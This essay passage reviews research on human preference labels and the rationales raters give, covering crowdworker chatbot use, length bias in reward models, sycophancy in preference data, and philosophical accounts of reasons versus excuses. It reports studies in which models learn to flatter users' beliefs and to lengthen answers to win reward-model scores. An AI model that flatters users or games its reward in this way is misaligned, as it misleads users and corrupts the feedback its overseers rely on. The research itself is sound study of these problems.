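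The first estimates of how often crowdworkers use language models to write their answers were high. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that workers on Mechanical Turk had used them for 33 to 46 percent of their summaries. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at about a third among 168 workers on Prolific. The task in that second study, summarizing scientific abstracts, was chosen partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a model.

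How often crowdworkers use language models to write their answers depends heavily on the website. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones for *A Penny for Your Prompts* that included some questions requiring written answers. Judging mainly by signs such as copying and pasting, they suspected under 10 percent of participants on Prolific of using a language model, but over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk, the source of both datasets. Each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model. Blocking copy and paste reduced suspected use on Mechanical Turk but also lowered the quality of the data.

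The latest estimate, based on direct observation, is much lower. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions they had made since December 2022. ChatGPT had contributed materially to 1.0 percent of the submissions (95 percent confidence interval, 0.72 to 1.32 percent). Although 68 percent of the workers had used it at least once, 5 percent of them accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions.

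This is good evidence that most work on Prolific is still human, but the rate of assistance for written rationales could be higher than the overall 1 percent, which includes studies that ask only for clicks. Sehgal and colleagues also could not see workers' use of other chatbots, which about three quarters of the workers used more than once a month. More than half of the assisted submissions included help with a personal or subjective response, such as a preference or an evaluation, and a rater's rationale is supposed to be that kind of response. Researchers approved 99.6 percent of the assisted work for payment, so workers had little financial reason to avoid assistance. Better-paid tasks had more assistance, though this doesn't show that higher pay causes it.

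### Better ways to collect explanations

Other researchers later rewrote the explanations for the questions in CoS-E, creating a set called ECQA. According to *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), ECQA is more complete and less repetitive, and it also includes reasons why the wrong options are wrong. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* cites a comparison in which people preferred the new explanations, and *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) describes ECQA as a replacement for explanations that were too noisy.

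Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend VCR, a dataset of questions about images, as a model of quality control. Its workers passed a qualifying exam, saw good examples, and received feedback from the lead researcher every 48 hours. Their rationales average 16 words, and almost every one is unique. They also wrote the questions and answers, so they were explaining their own answers. Because VCR combined all these measures, it's unclear which of them helped.

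Wiegreffe and Marasović also propose having a second worker edit each explanation, which reduced telltale patterns when other researchers tried it on sentence pairs. Editing makes sense for teaching a model why an answer is correct, but it is a bad way to learn what drove a rater's choice, because the editor knows the answers but not the rater. If a rater simply picked the longer of two answers about rice and wrote "more accurate", an editor could expand that into a careful comparison. Wiegreffe and Marasović's recommendation to collect the label and the explanation from the same person matters more for learning what drove the choice.

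## What raters say they reward and what their labels reward

When a rater gives both a label and an explanation, researchers can check one against the other. Two answers usually differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell from a single label why the rater chose one of them. With thousands of labels, researchers can estimate which features make raters more likely to pick an answer, then compare those estimates with the raters' instructions or stated reasons.

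### Weighing the features of an answer

Researchers first describe each answer by features such as its length, whether it uses a bulleted list, and how many of its facts are correct. They then fit the same kind of logistic model that gave weights for individual deciders, but usually fit it to the combined labels of many raters. The model multiplies the difference between answers A and B on each feature by a weight, then adds the results to get the log-odds that a rater prefers A, where 0 means an even chance.

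Suppose the fitted weights are 0.8 for length and 0.4 for correctness, and answer A is one unit longer than B and one unit less correct. The log-odds are 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.4, which gives A about a 60 percent chance of winning. If the two answers were equally long, the log-odds would be −0.4, and A's chance would be about 40 percent. Even if the guidelines tell raters to put correctness first and every rater says she does, the longer, less correct answer will still win more often than it loses.

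The meaning of the weights depends on the units of the features. If length has twice the weight of correctness, a unit of length is 500 words, and a unit of correctness is one factual error, then 500 extra words make up for two errors. If a unit of length is 20 words instead, the same weights imply that only 20 extra words make up for two errors, which is a much stronger preference for length. Researchers often use each feature's standard deviation as its unit. This makes the weights comparable within a dataset, but not between a dataset of short answers and a dataset of long ones.

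### Length, agreement and assertiveness

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used three sets of preference data to study how much reward models depend on length. Only one, WebGPT, has labels from human raters, who compared long answers to open-ended questions. The labels in the other two came from upvotes on technical question sites and from an automatic procedure.

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each set, then trained a language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). To see how much of the improvement in score came from length, they sorted the answers into 20-token bands and compared old and new answers within each band. Improvement within bands made up 2 percent of the total on WebGPT, 27 percent on the automatically labeled data and 53 percent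 on the technical questions. The 2 percent is uncertain because few of the old and new WebGPT answers were close enough in length to compare. When they kept the trained model closer to the original one, the figure was 15 percent.

The WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, even though the preferred answer in all three datasets was only slightly more likely to be the longer one. Both can be true because a reward model that has learned little else can follow length closely even if length predicts few of the labels, and this one predicted only 61.5 percent of them correctly. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data to remove the advantage of longer answers, its accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. But another change to the training roughly halved the correlation with length and raised accuracy slightly, to 62.5 percent, so predicting the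 labels evidently did not require relying on length so heavily.

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used a logistic model to look for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in the helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Wu later used. The model's features included whether an answer was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs. It predicted 71.3 percent of unseen labels, compared with about 72 percent for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the features captured nearly everything the larger model learned from these labels. With the other features held equal, raters were somewhat more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, though they also favored truthful answers.

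Agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account when they retested the finding in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The model's verdicts on whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the researchers' majority judgment on 92 percent of 299 test items. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote between two answers, and Community Alignment is a dataset in which raters from five countries chose among four.

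| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that raters generally prefer flattery. That seems right for Community Alignment and partly right for HH-RLHF, where raters rewarded agreement more when the claim was valid. It fits Chatbot Arena poorly, since visitors there favored agreement most strongly when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Unlike Sharma and colleagues' model, these figures don't control for other features, so some of the gap may come from differences in length or detail.

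In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) went further by varying a feature themselves. They used language models to produce answers that differed in assertiveness, then asked people to mark the errors. People were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive answers. Assertiveness apparently influenced how accurate an answer seemed, much as a teacher's warmth influenced how attractive students found his accent. The manipulation did not perfectly isolate assertiveness, because a model that rewrites an answer more assertively may also change its content.

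### Features that nobody listed in advance

Studies of length, agreement and assertiveness can only detect influences that researchers already suspect. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features without a prepared list. They converted each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a text is about, and subtracted one embedding from the other. A small neural network then represented each difference using 32 features, about four of which were active for any pair. A language model read pairs in which a feature was strong and described it in words, such as "uses emojis." The researchers kept only the descriptions that matched the feature's values in other pairs. They then estimated each feature's effect on the labels, holding the difference in length constant.

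Some of the effects were large. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the user's request lowered it by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points.

These features still miss much of what predicts the labels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.67 at predicting the labels, compared with 0.77 for a reward model. For HH-RLHF, the scores were 0.59 and 0.79. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. So their method can't test whether raters reward accuracy, which is the reason the invented rater gave for choosing the longer answer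 about rice.

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) used a language model to read individual comparisons and propose principles that might explain them. They then grouped similar principles and tested how well the principles accounted for the labels. When it proposes principles, the model is in much the same position as Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who guessed what would plausibly cause a judgment. Testing the principles against the labels can eliminate those that are plausible but don't predict the labels.

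Movva and colleagues compared their method with Findeis and colleagues' on five datasets, taking ten features per dataset from each method. Of the 50 features from each, 43 of Movva and colleagues' significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of Findeis and colleagues'. The principles from Findeis and colleagues' method tended to be general, such as answering the question directly and with specifics, and none captured Chatbot Arena visitors' preference for formatting. Movva and colleagues were evaluating their own method, and the two did equally well on one dataset about safety. But the comparison suggests that a list of sensible-sounding principles can predict labels fairly well and still omit something important.

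### Comparing labels with raters' own words

None of these results depends on what the raters said about their choices. The Community Alignment dataset lets researchers compare raters' explanations with their choices. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters explained their choice in 44 percent of the dataset's comparisons. One rater said they preferred an answer for its "measured advice" and for recognizing that each child develops at their own pace. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can also see how different people explain their choices on the same prompt.

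Movva and colleagues compared the explanations for 5,000 pairs with the features their method had found. A language model checked whether each explanation mentioned any of the four features active in that pair. It found a match for 60.4 percent of the explanations, compared with 33.3 percent when the researchers substituted four random inactive features.

This is good evidence that the explanations were about the answers in question, but much weaker evidence that they correctly identified what drove the choice. An active feature is one on which the two answers differ, whether or not it predicts which answer raters prefer. A rater who mentions a conspicuous difference will produce a match even if that difference did not affect her choice, and people in the swap experiments often cited real features of answers they had not chosen. The check also did not account for direction, so an explanation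 that praised a list would match a feature described as writing in paragraphs.

A stronger test would estimate weights for each rater and check whether the raters who often mention lists are also the ones whose choices depend on them. The dataset contains the information needed for this test, but the median rater completed only 26 conversations, while each decider in Morris and colleagues' study made 100 choices.

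Researchers can also use people's own accounts by letting them correct a model's guesses. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had 450 people make 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas, and 449 people choose between films. After each choice, about two thirds of them saw three inferences about themselves, such as that they like emotional depth. Some could accept or remove each inference, and others could adjust its strength on a five-level scale. The researchers then tested how well models with and without these edits predicted choices that weren't used to fit them.

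For the dilemmas, accepting or removing inferences improved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, and adjusting their strength improved it by 2.3. For the films, adjusting strength improved accuracy by 2.6 points, but accepting or removing inferences had no significant effect (−0.7 points). The edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. People's comments on their reasons therefore contained some information about their choices, although part of the gain could have come from people making their later choices fit inferences they had already accepted.

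Participants also compared two summaries of their preferences, one based on their edits and one based only on their choices. They preferred the edited summary in every condition, including the one in which the edits had not improved accuracy. So people's approval of a description of their preferences is poor evidence that it predicts their choices. These experiments did not involve choices between AI answers, where people may find it harder to recognize their own criteria.

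### What a weight can hide

A model can give length a large weight even if raters don't value length itself. Suppose raters care only about completeness, with a weight of 1, and each extra unit of length comes with 0.8 more units of completeness on average. A model that includes length but not completeness will give length a weight of about 0.8, as in the invented example above.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be more informative, and two of their experiments are relevant to this possibility. In the first, they generated eight answers to each question and picked the longest. In the second, they trained a model with a reward that depended only on length. Language models simulating human raters then compared the answers from each experiment with ordinary answers from the original model.

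| How the answers were produced | WebGPT | Technical questions | Automatically labeled data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |
| Trained for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Trained with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |

The simulated raters did not reliably prefer the longest of eight answers, which counts against the idea that longer answers are usually better. Yet training for length alone worked about as well as training with a reward model. On WebGPT, the model trained for length wrote shorter answers than the longest of eight (118 tokens against 141), so the training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to be more descriptive because it had to lengthen its answers without straying far from its original style. If so, length and useful detail are hard to separate even in an experiment. The simulated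 raters may also have had their own preference for length.

Holding length constant, as Movva and colleagues did, creates the opposite problem. Detailed advice takes more words, so if raters like detail, controlling for length will remove part of detail's effect from the estimate.

A weight can also mislead when an unlisted feature caused the choices. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The raters were probably rejecting answers that strayed from the question. In one of Movva and colleagues' examples, a user asked for outfit ideas for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or thrift shopping. In another, a user wanted help building a first website, and the rejected answer discussed hosting companies that use renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely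 to be the main explanation, since three quarters of the raters described their politics as center or left. One rater explained a choice by praising an answer for including sustainable sources, and anyone who knew only the pooled weight would think that explanation was mistaken.

Of the studies of answer features, only the one by Hosking and colleagues varied a feature and measured the effect on people's judgments. Singhal and colleagues changed the training data and the rewards. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena labels in which visitors had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. This raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. These experiments show what a reward model learns from labels, but not what influenced the people who supplied them. That is enough for some purposes, because a reward model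 will learn that sustainability predicts rejection whatever caused the rejections.

Pooled weights may also fail to describe any individual rater, because opposite preferences cancel out. Opposite reactions to the spilled coffee would have cancelled out in the same way in Nisbett and Bellows' averages. When Movva and colleagues let weights vary between Community Alignment raters, the raters differed far more on formatting than on anything else. Most preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. Giving each rater her own weight for this one feature slightly improved predictions of her other choices.

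Preferences also conflicted between datasets. For example, flippant jokes helped an answer in Chatbot Arena and hurt it in HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on a mixture of datasets may therefore not match the preferences of any group that supplied the labels.

### Labels without a settled preference

A rater may have no stable preference to describe. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge the same answers from Anthropic's data in two ways, at different times. In one task, they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they compared two answers and picked the better one or stated no preference. A student's two judgments matched on 60 percent of the pairs. On 12 percent, the student favored one answer in the first task and the other answer in the second.

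Two different students comparing the same pair agreed 59 percent of the time, so by this measure students agreed with themselves barely more than with one another. The gap was wider after correction for chance agreement (0.50 with themselves, 0.40 with one another). This is close to the repeat test that Wu left for future work, but the change of task must explain some of the inconsistency.

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that developers should check whether labels record preferences before deciding how to combine them. It borrows two ideas from social science. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant, and might form differently on another day.

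Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings on a scale, not choices between answers. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI answers from 1 to 100, they found 44 cases where the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. One rater scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These shares can't be applied to labels in general, because the researchers examined only inconsistent cases. They also classified the cases largely by whether they could imagine someone having a real preference about the content. And a score can shift by 15 points without changing which of two answers the person prefers.

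In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of requests that the researchers considered equivalent. About 17 percent of the time, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. Inattention doesn't easily explain this, because the data exclude people who failed attention checks. But the pair that most often had such large differences was about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and people rated one version 15 points more harmful on average, so they may have seen a real difference between the two.

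Ghafouri and colleagues also tested the effect of leaving out inconsistent raters. The more consistent half rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. In the main text, they report that removing the other half changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. In the appendix, which describes repeated samples of five raters, they report that 17 requests changed verdict when only consistent raters voted and 11 when only inconsistent raters did. The 18.6 percent figure may combine the two, since 28 requests would be 18.6 percent of about 150. If so, removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11 percent of the verdicts.

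It is also unclear whether these raters were inconsistent in the relevant sense. The measure compares how much a person's ratings vary among requests on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary among random requests. A careful rater who distinguishes mild from severe requests within a theme would therefore score worse than one who condemns them all equally. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent raters would improve the reward model.

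When raters have no settled preference, their labels' effect on the fitted weights depends on how they choose. If they choose at random, all the weights shrink roughly in proportion, as with Wu's randomly reversed labels, so in the invented example length would still count about twice as much as correctness.

If raters who have no view on which answer is better instead pick the one that looks more thorough, the weight for length will grow relative to the weight for correctness. Length would then actually influence their labels, even if few of them want longer answers.

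## Whether a reason that did not cause a choice can express a person's values

The rater who picked the longer answer about rice and wrote "more accurate" was wrong about what drove her choice. She may still care about accuracy. If so, her note is a bad explanation of one label but may be a true statement about her. The argument for reading it that way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. She sincerely cites accuracy as her reason.
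2. Accuracy did not cause her choice.
3. She would endorse accuracy as a reason on reflection, and it would guide her in other cases.
4. So her note expresses something she values.

The same argument can defend less innocent explanations. Suppose a manager hires a man over a woman because of their sex, but says that the man had more experience. He may believe what he says and think that experience matters. The first two premises are then true of him, but they would also be true if experience were only a convenient excuse. The argument therefore has to rely mainly on the third premise to distinguish a reason that expresses his values from an excuse.

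### What Davidson's claim rules out

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts must cause the action. Many of his contemporaries thought that reasons couldn't be causes. As *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts, they denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" gives a cause of the kneeling. Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that view.

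For Davidson, a reason consists of something a person wants and a belief about how to get it. Lepore and Ludwig explain that the reason must justify the action at least minimally from the person's own point of view, and must also cause it. According to *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a set of lecture notes, his main argument for the second requirement is that there is no real alternative. The person who vacuumed early only to annoy a neighbor also knew that there would be no time later. It is hard to see what could make annoying the neighbor the reason they acted on, except that it moved them to act.

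On this view, the manager did not hire the man for his experience, even if that would have been a good reason. But Davidson's claim is only about what can explain the choice. The manager may still value experience, and Davidson's argument for the claim assumes that people have reasons they don't act on.

A reason can also cause a choice indirectly, which makes the second premise harder to establish than it looks. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, argues that automatic moral judgments may reflect earlier moral reasoning that has become automatic. Similarly, a rater could have once checked many answers, found that the longer ones were usually more accurate, and picked long answers without thinking ever since. Length drives her choices today, but she favors it only because of accuracy. Such a history is easy to make up afterward, so it needs evidence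 of what she used to do.

### Stating a reason as making a commitment

People who state a reason may be making up their minds rather than reporting a cause. The philosopher Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), points out that when someone asks us whether we believe something, we normally think about the matter itself instead of searching our minds for a belief. If someone asks a rater whether accuracy matters more than length, she will think about what makes an answer good and make up her mind as she answers. Moran contrasts this with a patient who accepts on her analyst's word that she feels betrayed. The patient may be right, but she knows about the feeling only in the way an observer could.

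Read this way, "more accurate" expresses the rater's view of what makes one answer better than another, and learning that length influenced her choice does not refute that view. But Moran's account does not give her special authority about what caused a choice she made a minute ago, or guarantee that she will act on what she has decided.

The philosopher Victoria McGeer puts more weight on what people do after they give a reason. On her account, our descriptions of our own minds are partly commitments. Someone who says she values accuracy gives other people grounds to complain if she then ignores an error, and she can make the description true by acting on it. In her view, people are authorities on themselves partly because they live up to what they have said.

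This fits the manager better than the rater. When they fill the next vacancy, his colleagues can remind him of what he said about experience. The rater types her note and goes on to the next pair of answers, and probably nobody will compare the note with her later choices.

### Moral judgments that outlast their reasons

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argues that most moral reasoning comes after the judgment it supports. In his model, a person who hears about an act feels at once that it is wrong, without being aware of weighing any evidence. When somebody asks her why, she looks for arguments as a lawyer would for a client. Her arguments may still influence other people, mainly by triggering new intuitions in them. Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way to a moral judgment on their own, but expects this to be rare and to happen mostly when the first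 intuition is weak.

Haidt's best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on vacation. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt and two colleagues interviewed 31 students, and the interviewer argued against whatever reasons they gave for condemning the siblings. Stanley (2019) reports that 80 percent said at first that the siblings' behavior was not OK, and that only 32 percent thought it was OK by the end. People mentioned inbreeding, then remembered the contraception. They mentioned emotional harm, although the story rules it out. Many finally said that they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong, a reaction psychologists call moral dumbfounding.

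If the students had based their judgments on these reasons, more of them should have changed their minds. A later experiment seems to support this interpretation. According to the web page *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and Bjorklund reported in 2008 that burdening people's working memory made them more dumbfounded but did not change their judgments. We would expect this result if people use reasoning only to defend their judgments, but also if they were applying a rule simple enough to need little thought, such as "incest is wrong."

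Even if Haidt is right about what caused the students' judgments, their failed reasons may still express their values. A student who mentions inbreeding, then drops the point when she remembers the contraception, counts harm to a possible child only when that harm is at stake. People treat considerations they take seriously this way. She still lacks a reason for her verdict on Julie and Mark.

### Whether the students had reasons after all

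Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that most people in such interviews do have reasons, but that the interviewer leads them to stop giving those reasons. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the siblings keeping their secret, but only 25 for their relationship being unharmed and 20 for the siblings and those close to them suffering no bad consequences.

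Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved of the siblings' behavior. The interviewer told 19 of these that no harm had occurred or would occur. None changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they picked from a list fell from about 2 to 0.3. At some point in the interview, 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 believed that there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out such inconsistencies, the students agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. About a third couldn't explain why they had, and most of the others said they had felt pressure or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm.

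This is good evidence that the interview makes people look as if they have no reasons when they do. The question may also contribute. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less likely to be dumbfounded by a harmless but offensive act when they had to justify their judgment of the person who did it rather than of the act.

In their last study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students and found four who disapproved even though they accepted both that the siblings had done no harm and that harmless acts are not wrong. In interviews, one changed her verdict, one gave up the principle, and one said he had only meant to report the social norm. The fourth admitted that his answers were inconsistent but did not change them, so he was the only one of the 53 students left dumbfounded.

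A person can have a reason for a judgment without basing the judgment on it. McHugh, McGann and colleagues illustrate this in *Reasons or rationalizations* with two bored friends. John suggests a swim, and Pat says it's too much effort. John adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, and Pat says, "Yeah exactly!" Pat may well dislike crowds, but they were not why he declined.

McHugh and colleagues put the story of Julie and Mark to 502 people online, and 88 of them chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason." Only 9 of these had no reason by Royzman and colleagues' standard, which is 1.8 percent of the sample and almost the same rate as one student in 53. McHugh and colleagues then used a stricter standard. They credited people with a principle only if those people had also expressed it in their own words, and with a principle about harm only if they also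 applied it to other risky activities, such as boxing. By this standard, 69 people had no reason. Most of the difference between the two groups' results comes from what each counts as a person's reason, so the results hardly conflict.

The stricter standard has some merit. Of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behavior, 66 had endorsed a belief or principle that Royzman and colleagues would accept as a reason for condemning it, so agreeing with a principle is weak evidence that someone uses it. The question about boxing seems less fair. In a smaller study, only one of 111 people applied the harm principle consistently, but under that principle any activity in which someone might get hurt would be wrong. Hardly anybody believes that, and a person can reasonably accept the risks of boxing while objecting to the risk that siblings take with their relationship.

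None of these studies establishes what caused the judgments. Royzman and colleagues found that students' doubts that the siblings' relationship would be unharmed predicted their disapproval better than their disgust did. But Haidt had already used a study of abortion to explain why such evidence is weak. People who thought that life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, but their opposition may have produced the belief. Royzman and colleagues accept that their students' beliefs about harm may likewise have come partly from judging the act to be wrong. Those students would then have sincerely held a reason that came from the judgment it supports.

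### Values that begin as explanations

If a judgment can produce a belief that supports it, an explanation may also produce a value the person did not have before. Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that this is roughly the purpose of rationalization, by which he means inventing beliefs and desires that would have made a past action rational. People often then adopt these beliefs and desires. In one experiment he cites, researchers led people to believe they had unconsciously picked one of two vacation destinations. People then liked their supposed pick more than before. Since they had not really chosen, their existing preferences can't explain the change.

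Cushman argues that instincts, habits and social norms influence much of what we do, and that they contain useful information we may never have put into words. In Fiji, a taboo stops pregnant and nursing women from eating certain seafood, most of which is toxic. A woman might avoid it because others do, then explain her choice by supposing that the food is dangerous. She is wrong about why she avoided it, but her new belief is mostly true, and she can use it to protect a sick relative. Cushman calls this a useful fiction, and claims only that such fictions are beneficial on average.

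He compares the process to working backward from a choice with Bayes' rule:

Pr(reason | choice) ∝ Pr(choice | reason) × Pr(reason)

A reason seems likely if it would have led to the choice and was plausible to begin with. Suppose the rater picks the long answer and considers only two reasons, length and accuracy. She would pick that answer 90 percent of the time if she judged by length and 60 percent of the time if she judged by accuracy, but she starts out 90 percent sure that she judges by accuracy. Multiplying each reason's starting probability by the chance that it would lead to her choice gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for length and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for accuracy. She therefore ends up about 86 percent sure that accuracy was her reason, although length predicts her choice better. Nisbett and Wilson also thought that people explain themselves by what is plausible. Cushman adds that the rater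 then comes to care more about accuracy because she thinks she acted on it.

This would make the third premise true, but only from then on, because a value she acquires by explaining a choice cannot be one she had when she made it.

Several psychologists and philosophers have disputed Cushman's account. Altay and Mercier (2020) agree that rationalization evolved, but say the data don't show it improves decisions. They think it protects people's reputations, and that it affects what people do because others hold them to account. If so, a cited reason may guide someone mainly when others are likely to notice. Thomas and Sarnecka object that rationalization sometimes helps people make better decisions by making their beliefs less accurate. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions how strong the evidence for rationalization is. Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues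 (2020), in *The rationale of rationalization*, broadly accept the idea of a useful fiction, but find it unclear whether Cushman regards beliefs and desires themselves as real.

Cushman measures usefulness by biological fitness, which is a bigger problem for the question of what people value, because a desire can promote fitness even if the person would reject it on reflection. People can also extract beliefs from unjust norms. If the manager favors men because people around him do, and explains this to himself by deciding that men make better managers, he has learned from a norm in the way Cushman describes and has become more prejudiced.

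Bortolotti, who gave the example of the three shoppers choosing stockings, defends confabulation on narrower grounds. She argues that giving an explanation, even a wrong one, helps people see themselves as competent agents who choose for reasons, and lets them share information about their choices that others can respond to. A shopper influenced by the stockings' position also has no better explanation available, because she doesn't know that position affected her.

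But a person with a satisfying explanation has little reason to look for another. This does the shopper almost no harm. The manager, if he is satisfied that experience decided the matter, won't think to check whether he has been passing over experienced women. Each new decision he explains in the same way will also seem to confirm that he is fair. Unlike the shopper, he could find a better explanation by reviewing his past decisions, so Bortolotti's defense applies less well to him.

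### Telling a value from an excuse

People produce an excuse to defend a choice they have already made, so they should lose interest in the excuse once the choice no longer needs defending, whereas a value should continue to influence them. To tell whether a stated reason is an excuse or expresses a value, an investigator has to separate it from the choice it first defended, and there are at least four ways to do this.

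The easiest test is to ask again later. The manager could say how much experience matters before he sees any applications, and again a month after the decision. The annotators in *VariErr NLI* no longer endorsed some of their own explanations when they reviewed them later. The delay matters because, as Haidt notes, making people search for reasons can temporarily change their attitudes. Stability alone proves little, though, since a person can repeat a slogan for years without acting on it.

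A second test is whether the reason guides the person in new cases. When choosing between two men, does the manager prefer the more experienced one? Would Pat turn down a crowded outing that takes no effort? The new cases shouldn't remind the person of the earlier explanation, or his choices may only show that he wants to seem consistent.

The third test, whether the person accepts the reason when it goes against what he wants, is probably the most informative. The investigator presents the manager with a woman who has more experience than the man. If experience was only an excuse, he will probably give it less weight now that it favors her. A real value can lose to another consideration, so one failure is not decisive and this test also takes several cases. Two of the students whom Royzman and colleagues interviewed had said that harmless acts are not wrong but had condemned an act they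 considered harmless. One gave up her verdict and the other gave up the principle. By this test only the first was committed to the principle, although McHugh and colleagues point out that the interview put pressure on them to be consistent.

Finally, the investigator can tell the person what drove the choice. If the manager values experience, learning that he chose by sex gives him a reason to reconsider the decision. If he finds a new reason for hiring the same man, experience was probably an excuse. He might also repeat that experience matters but refuse to reconsider. His words would then be very weak evidence that he values experience, because he could easily say them even if he didn't.

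The rater's case is slightly different, because she may value accuracy without being good at detecting errors. If she picks a long answer that contains a mistake, she may have missed it, so the investigator should point it out before seeing whether she still prefers that answer. After learning that length influenced her, she might find that both answers give the same figure for cooked rice and say that accuracy gives her no reason to prefer either. Her note would then express a real value, even though it misstated both the cause of her choice and the difference between the answers. It would still reveal little about her in particular, since almost all raters would say they value accuracy.

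A person who defends a swapped choice may be making an excuse, voicing a passing thought or expressing a new value. In one case, a participant picks a blond woman's photograph, receives the other one, and praises its dark hair. If she is no more likely to choose dark-haired women in new pairs, she was probably just finding something nice to say. A participant who argues for the reverse of her own answer on a moral survey is harder to interpret. If she has returned to her original view a month later, her argument did not express a lasting value. But swaps can also shift people's later preferences toward the option they rejected. If she keeps the new view, applies it to other cases, accepts it when it is inconvenient, and still holds it after the experimenter explains the trick, she now values what she defended. Both Moran and McGeer could then accept the view as her own, though it would not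 be evidence of what she valued when she filled in the survey.

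## How far rationales can stand as ground truth about preferences

A developer who finds the note "more accurate" beside the longer answer about rice can use it in three ways:

- As a report of what caused the label. The note is correct if accuracy, or the rater's impression of it, drove her choice.
- As a statement of the standard she thinks should decide such cases. The note is correct if she would endorse accuracy on reflection and apply it elsewhere.
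- As an argument for the longer answer. The note is sound if that answer really is more accurate and this is a good reason to prefer it.

Her note is at best an incomplete report and fails as an argument, but it may still be a true statement of her standard.

A rationale can be a poor report of what drove a rater's choice and still be a good argument for it. If she thinks of her reason only after choosing, it is a bad report, but a point about a missing product name is still just as good an argument. If she writes what the guidelines reward, she may misstate her own standard. If she pastes in a reason from a chatbot, the developer learns almost nothing about her, though the argument may be excellent.

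A convincing rationale can mislead, so someone has to check it against the answers. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that rationales GPT-4o wrote for and against possible answers to questions swayed people's judgments of how plausible those answers were.

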